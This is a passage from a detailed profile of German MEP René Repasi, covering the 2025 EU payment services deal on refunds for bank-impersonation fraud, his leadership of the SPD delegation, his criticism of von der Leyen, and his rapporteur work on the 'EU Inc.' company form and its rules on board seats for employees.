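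The Parliament and the Council agreed on new payment services rules in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank must refund the full amount if a fraudster posing as one of its employees tricks a customer into approving a payment, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and informs the bank. The bank must also refund the full amount if a fraudster initiates or changes a payment, and cover customers' losses if it lacked proper fraud prevention.

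Banks get new duties meant to stop fraud before money is lost. They must check that the recipient's name matches the account number and refuse the payment if it does not. They must offer spending limits and ways to block payments, and the recipient's bank must freeze transactions it finds suspicious. Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* reports that banks will also have to share information about fraud with each other.

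For example, a customer might get a call from someone claiming to be from her bank's security department, who says that criminals are emptying her account and that she must move 8,000 euros to a safe one. If she approved the transfer, she would probably lose all the money under the old law, but under the new one she gets it back after going to the police and telling her bank.

The bank then has to look for someone to share the loss. Suppose the customer had first entered her phone number on a fake bank page she found through a social network. If the network had failed to remove the page after someone reported it, the bank could claim the money from the network. If nobody had reported it, the bank would bear the loss. If the caller had posed as a police officer instead of a bank employee, the refund for bank impersonation would not apply, and the customer would lose the 8,000 euros unless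 she could show that the bank had failed in its duties.

Repasi called the liability of platforms "a win for the Parliament", his clearest statement in 2025 about making large technology companies pay under EU law. But the liability is limited, because a platform owes money only to a bank that has reimbursed a customer. Fake investment advertisements, a common type of fraud on social networks, usually involve no bank impersonation, so the bank may not have to refund the victim. If the bank does not, a platform that ignored repeated warnings about the advertisement still owes nothing.

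The regulation also requires anyone who advertises financial services on a very large platform or search engine to show that they are legally allowed to offer them in the country concerned, or that they are advertising for someone who is. This could well prevent more fraud than the liability rule if the platforms check advertisers' documents properly.

Technology companies opposed the liability rule, arguing that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal online content, already governs what a platform must do after someone reports such content. But that law does not require platforms to reimburse banks. If a platform earns money from a fraudulent advertisement and leaves it up after a warning, it seems fair that the platform should pay for the losses that follow.

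The banks have a stronger case. The European Banking Federation (EBF 2024) welcomed parts of the reform but wanted changes to the rules on fraud and liability. Banks object that the refund makes them pay for risks they cannot control, such as a forged number on a customer's phone, and that it shifts the cost of fraud without reducing it. Repasi said after the deal that banks would have to share more of the burden "if they fail to do their part". That describes the rule on missing fraud prevention, but the refund for impersonation does not depend on any failure by the bank.

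There is still a good argument for the refund. A bank, unlike the victim, can delay an unusual transfer and spread its losses over millions of customers, and having to refund fraud gives it a reason to invest in prevention. But it is difficult to decide how far refunds should extend. In Parltrack's *27 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2023/0210(COD)*, Repasi reworded but kept a passage warning that refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionately expensive and might make customers less careful.

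The Parliament had wanted to extend the refund beyond cases where the fraudster poses as the bank, but the final deal does not. This limit is somewhat arbitrary, because a victim who trusts a fake police officer is no more careless than one who trusts a fake banker. The United Kingdom has gone further. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost.

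One smaller demand is easier to trace to Repasi. An amendment with his name on it called for a free telephone line with human support for customers who want to report actual or suspected fraud. The deal guarantees access to human customer support and not only to chatbots. He may not have been the only one who asked for this, but the amendment came two years before he announced the deal as rapporteur.

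The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 22 April 2026, and ECON followed on 5 May by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council and the plenary still had to hold formal votes before the regulation could be published. It will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the duty to check names will apply after 27 months, according to PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026). The refund for bank impersonation therefore cannot apply before early 2028, and in late 2026 the existing distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments still determines who bears the loss.

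## Leading the SPD delegation and negotiating the EU company form

The SPD members chose Repasi as their chair on 12 March 2024, when he had been in the Parliament for barely two years. He succeeded Jens Geier, who stepped down after seven years in the post, according to Table.Media.

The Parliament's groups are alliances of national parties, and the members from each party also meet separately to agree how to vote and whom to propose for committee posts. The delegation's chair runs these meetings, bargains with the group's leadership and speaks for the delegation in public, but has no formal power over legislation. The post also gives Repasi a place in the SPD's national leadership in Berlin. This is useful because the SPD was in the German government when he took over, and German ministers vote in the Council on the laws he negotiates in the Parliament.

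In June 2024 the SPD won 13.9% of the German vote, its worst result in a European election, and 14 seats, two fewer than in 2019. The Italian and Spanish Social Democrats won 21 and 20 seats, so the Germans have less influence in the S&D Group than Germany's size would suggest.

That July, Repasi left IMCO and became a full member of ECON and JURI, and the S&D coordinator in JURI. His university profile still listed IMCO in 2025, but the S&D Group's page does not. He is also a substitute in the industry committee and the subcommittee on tax, and a member of the delegation for relations with China. His largest file since then has been in company law, which JURI handles.

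### Criticism of von der Leyen

In Scotland in July 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, agreed a trade deal with the United States. The EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and promised to cut its own tariffs on American industrial goods. On 18 September, a week after her annual State of the Union speech, Repasi attacked both the deal and the speech in *Submission is not a strategy*, an article for the Progressive Post, a magazine of the European Social Democrats' think tank.

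He argued that the EU should have used its trading power as leverage, but had instead left punitive tariffs on steel and aluminium in place. Von der Leyen had then presented "a retreat dressed up as victory". He also accused her of concentrating power in the Commission. She had announced more than 250 initiatives in her second term, many without budgets or deadlines, and her speech had offered little on social rights.

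The article is more moderate than its title. Repasi conceded that Europe had negotiated from weakness, with its eastern flank under threat and its budgets stretched, and he would apparently have accepted the deal if it had been honestly described as a "reluctant compromise". If so, much of the dispute is about how von der Leyen presented it. He did not name a countermeasure that would have produced better terms. His point about leverage is also doubtful, because an economy that sells more goods to the United States than it buys has more to lose from a tariff war.

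Other observers put more of the blame on national governments. The Good Lobby's *Von der Leyen at a crossroads* (2025) describes her as constrained by governments that block joint action on trade and foreign policy and then blame Brussels. According to CEPS's *Why Ursula von der Leyen’s second term is struggling* (2025), a Commission President's authority also depends on circumstances and on the EU's powers, and the centralised style that Repasi criticised was an asset during the pandemic. The think tank Bruegel is closer to Repasi's view. It agrees with von der Leyen that Europe is in a fight, but finds that she often settles for the least that all member states can agree on.

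Repasi's claim about the Parliament's role is better supported, at least on defence. The Council adopted SAFE, a scheme of defence loans, under an emergency clause in the treaties that gives the Parliament no vote. The Parliament challenged this before the Court of Justice in August 2025. The trade deal is a weaker example, because the EU could not cut its tariffs without legislation, on which the Parliament had a say. The Council gave the two regulations final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026).

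His S&D Group was not ready to remove von der Leyen either. It opposed the no-confidence motion that the far right forced to a vote in July 2025, two months before the article. She survived by 360 votes to 175, with 18 abstentions, according to DW. Repasi could criticise her sharply, but the Social Democrats had no better majority to work with.

### Twenty-seven company laws

A founder who sets up a company in Rotterdam and expands to Munich and Milan faces three sets of rules on matters such as boards, share transfers and notaries. Investors have the same problem when they buy into companies in different countries. A "28th regime" would leave the 27 national systems in place and add a European company form that founders could choose instead.

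Slow courts are another obstacle. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, Repasi told the Agence Europe journalist Paulic that investors complained of waiting nine years for a final ruling in Italy (*Launching enhanced cooperation on 28th regime “would be absurd”*). In Delaware, where many US companies register, specialised judges need only months. A new company form does not speed up Italian courts, so Repasi wanted experts to settle disputes between companies out of court.

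Repasi had started work on the subject well before the Commission's proposal. His *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on the 28th Regime* (2025) names him as both its rapporteur and the author of the idea. Parliament uses this special type of own-initiative report to formally request a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses.

JURI adopted the report on 11 December 2025. It called for a company form named S.EU, short for *Societas Europaea Unificata*, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs set out their vision for 28th business regime*. The EU would create it through a "maximum harmonisation" directive, which bars member states from setting stricter or looser rules. Any limited liability company not listed on a stock exchange could use the form. The report also called for help with employee share ownership, faster dispute resolution and strong protection for employees'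 rights to board seats.

The plenary adopted it on 20 January 2026. Repasi said the part on board seats had taken months to negotiate and that everyone, including the unions, had accepted the compromise. But in *European Parliament recognises risks of 28th Company Regime*, the European Trade Union Confederation used the vote to call on the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, to rethink the whole approach.

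### The Commission's proposal

The Commission presented its proposal for "EU Inc." on 18 March 2026. Founders could register a company online within 48 hours for no more than 100 euros, with no minimum capital. They could also transfer shares digitally and wind up a failed start-up through a simplified procedure. Employees with stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, would pay tax only when they sold the shares.

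Unlike the Parliament, the Commission proposed a regulation, which applies directly. It based the proposal on Article 114 of the EU treaty, the general power to harmonise rules for the single market. Repasi objects that Article 114 cannot be used where the treaty contains a more specific power. The specific power for company law, Article 50, allows only directives. A regulation could also be based on Article 352, but that requires all 27 governments to agree.

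If the Court of Justice found the legal basis wrong, it could annul the regulation after thousands of founders had registered companies under it. The Court can keep the effects of an annulled law in force, so these companies would probably not be dissolved immediately, but few investors would want to wait for the outcome. A directive, however, has to be put into national law by all 27 member states, and most of them missed the deadline for Repasi's own directive on repair. A start-up that wants the same rules across the EU therefore has good reason to prefer a regulation.

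JURI made Repasi its lead rapporteur in April (Agence Europe, *René Repasi remains European Parliament rapporteur on proposed 28th company law regime*, 2026). At a debate with McGrath on 4 May, he said the proposal was a step in the right direction but "lacked sufficient safeguards" for workers (Agence Europe, *EUInc*).

### The draft report

Repasi's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2026), dated 29 June, is 151 pages long and contains more than 240 amendments. It keeps online registration and the 100-euro limit, but changes the deadline from 48 hours to two working days and allows more time if the risk of fraud is higher. Authorities would have to check who the founders are and whether their information is reliable. Repasi leaves the legal basis unchanged, citing the time constraints set by the EU institutions, although he explains his doubts at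 length in the explanatory statement. This is an awkward compromise for a professor of EU law, since any flaw in the legal basis would remain.

The draft also brings back two ideas from the January resolution. One is out-of-court settlement of disputes between businesses, which Repasi hopes will reproduce part of Delaware's appeal. Parties could still go to court if it failed. The other is "steward ownership", which separates control of a company from its profits. Stewards hold the votes but receive no dividends, while investors can receive dividends but have no vote on how to run the company. This protects a company from a hostile takeover or from heirs who want to sell it. But nobody can reverse the choice, and venture capital funds that expect a say may decide not to invest.

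On employee ownership, Repasi keeps the stock options and adds a plan under which employees receive shares directly, including in return for work. Neither may replace normal wages. He told Science|Business that employees who receive shares should also get voting rights (*Proposed list of banned non-innovative economic activities causes concerns among MEPs*).

Repasi declared input from more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the metalworkers' union IG Metall, the employers' federation BusinessEurope, the payment company Stripe, law professors from Heidelberg and Rotterdam, and a German foundation that campaigns for steward ownership.

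### Who gets seats on the board

The main dispute is over employees' right to elect some of the people who supervise management. In Germany, they elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in companies with more than 2,000. Many other member states have such rights, with different thresholds and fewer seats. Estonia has none for private companies.

Suppose two founders in Berlin register their software company as an EU Inc. in Estonia when it has ten employees. Some years later it has 600, all in Germany. If it were a GmbH, the usual German limited company, the employees would elect two members of a six-person supervisory board. Under the Commission's text, the rules of the country of registration apply, so the employees would not elect any board members. EU law protects existing employee board seats when a company moves across a border, but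 that protection would not apply here because the company never had such seats.

Under Repasi's draft, the rules would depend on where the employees work. Once the company passed the German threshold, its employees would get their two seats, wherever the founders had registered it. If it had employees in several countries with such rights, the highest level of protection would apply. *EU Connect snippet*, a commentary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that where this test does not determine which rules apply, the company and its employees would negotiate, as in the existing European Company, a form designed for larger businesses.

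The draft is not entirely clear about when the highest level applies. The explanatory statement applies it to companies with workers in "several" member states, but the amended recital requires employees in more than two countries with board-level rights. A company with staff only in Germany and Sweden might therefore qualify under the statement but not under the recital.

Repasi told Paulic that he wanted to preserve the German standard without imposing it on France, which is difficult because a company has only one board. If an EU Inc. had 2,000 employees in France and 600 in Germany, the highest level would presumably be the German one, and a mostly French company would have to follow it. Otherwise, the German employees would lose their rights because most of their colleagues are French. Neither result fits his aim, though the first at least affects only companies that have chosen to employ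 hundreds of people in Germany.

Founders can already avoid giving German workers board seats by using an ordinary Estonian company. EU Inc. would make this cheaper and give it a European label. Repasi wants EU Inc. to be a "seal of quality" and fears that it will become known as a way to avoid national protections. His rule would help prevent that, but it would do less for German workers, because a founder determined to keep them off the board could still choose the Estonian form.

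The rule's effect on start-ups would depend on where their employees work. A company with 40 employees in Germany would not be affected. In Sweden, employees can claim board seats once a company has 25 employees, so a start-up with an office in Stockholm could be affected early.

### Unions, start-ups and the centre-right

The unions wanted to restrict EU Inc. to start-ups and growing companies. According to Science|Business, the ETUC warned that it could otherwise become "a deregulation tool open to large multinational groups". Repasi refused, replying that start-ups can also undercut labour standards and that founders would lose time if they had to change their company's legal form just as it was growing. Both points seem right, but a size limit would have kept out the large employers for which German board rights matter most.

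The unions also worry about labour inspections. Repasi had raised this issue himself, using the example of an Estonian company whose staff work in the Netherlands. His draft makes clear that the labour law of the country where people work continues to apply. A Dutch inspector would therefore enforce Dutch law, but would also need to see the company's records, which may be in Tallinn.

Instead of a size limit, Repasi proposed a list of seven activities for which nobody could use an EU Inc.: construction, cleaning, hospitality, road freight, residential care, meat processing and private security. The Commission could change the list later. The official reason is that companies in these fields are unlikely to develop anything new. Yet Repasi had told Paulic that he doubted anyone could define an innovative company and that it was best to avoid the debate, which the list reopens. A company that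 cleans offices with robots of its own design would presumably be excluded, while a conventional accountancy firm could register.

The draft's other justification, that these sectors carry a higher risk of labour-law abuse, is better. If lawmakers rely on it, they should judge the list by evidence of abuse rather than guesses about innovation.

Iwona Biernat, legal counsel for the start-up initiative that put EU Inc. on the political agenda, wants to remove the power to exclude sectors. She argues that founders and investors should not have to wonder whether a company's business might later be excluded. She also thinks that company law is the wrong place to reopen social policy, and that too much reliance on national rules would make EU Inc. an add-on. She did welcome the employee shares and a central digital register. *The good the bad and everything you need to know* (2026), from the app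 developers' trade association ACT, finds that the draft preserves the digital core but falls short of what start-ups asked for.

The centre-right EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, puts simplicity first. In the full title of its *EU Inc*, the group calls for "one company, not 27 different ones". That is hard to reconcile with a board whose make-up depends on where the staff work. But the Commission's version would not be a single company form either, because national law would fill every gap in the regulation, so an Estonian EU Inc. would differ from a Dutch one. The liberal Renew group is somewhere in between. Its negotiator, Pascal Canfin, welcomed the safeguards against letterbox companies, which have little more than an address in their country of registration, but planned amendments on the excluded sectors.

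### Stalled in the Parliament

The governments were first to settle their negotiating position, in the Council on 23 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026). The Council kept the 48 hours and the 100 euros but relied more on national registers than on the Commission's central portal, according to Hoeijmakers's *EU Inc* (2026). It also removed the insolvency rules and limited the stock options to smaller companies, with thresholds of 750 employees and 150 million euros in turnover. Bonini's *28esimo regime, il Consiglio dà più prerogative e più tempo agli Stati* (2026) reported that the member states had given themselves more powers and more time. Repasi's draft keeps the central portal and the simplified insolvency procedure, so on these points he is closer to the Commission and the start-ups than the governments are.

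The Parliament was also due to adopt its own position in October. At the end of the month, JURI members were still arguing over workers' rights, according to Euronews' *Start-ups wollen Tempo, Gewerkschaften Schutz* (2026). Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported that adoption in 2026 looked difficult.

Repasi had predicted the deadlock in the spring, when he said that the law would not go forward without the Social Democrats and that they could not support it unless it dealt properly with board seats. He also opposed letting a smaller group of countries go ahead alone, an option von der Leyen had raised, because Germany and France might stay out, and he thought a 28th regime without them would make no sense.

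His threat is credible but not certain to work. The EPP and the groups to its right have enough seats to pass a law without the Social Democrats, and in November 2025 they used that majority to weaken rules on companies' environmental and human rights duties. But the far right did not back the January report, and parties that want fewer powers for Brussels may not support a European company form. The EPP may therefore still need Repasi's votes, which gives him a reason to hold out on board seats and the EPP a reason to test how far he will go.

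Once JURI agrees, the proposal must still go through a plenary vote and the trilogue. Even a quick compromise in November would have left only a few weeks for both, so as of early December, adoption before the end of the year is hardly realistic.
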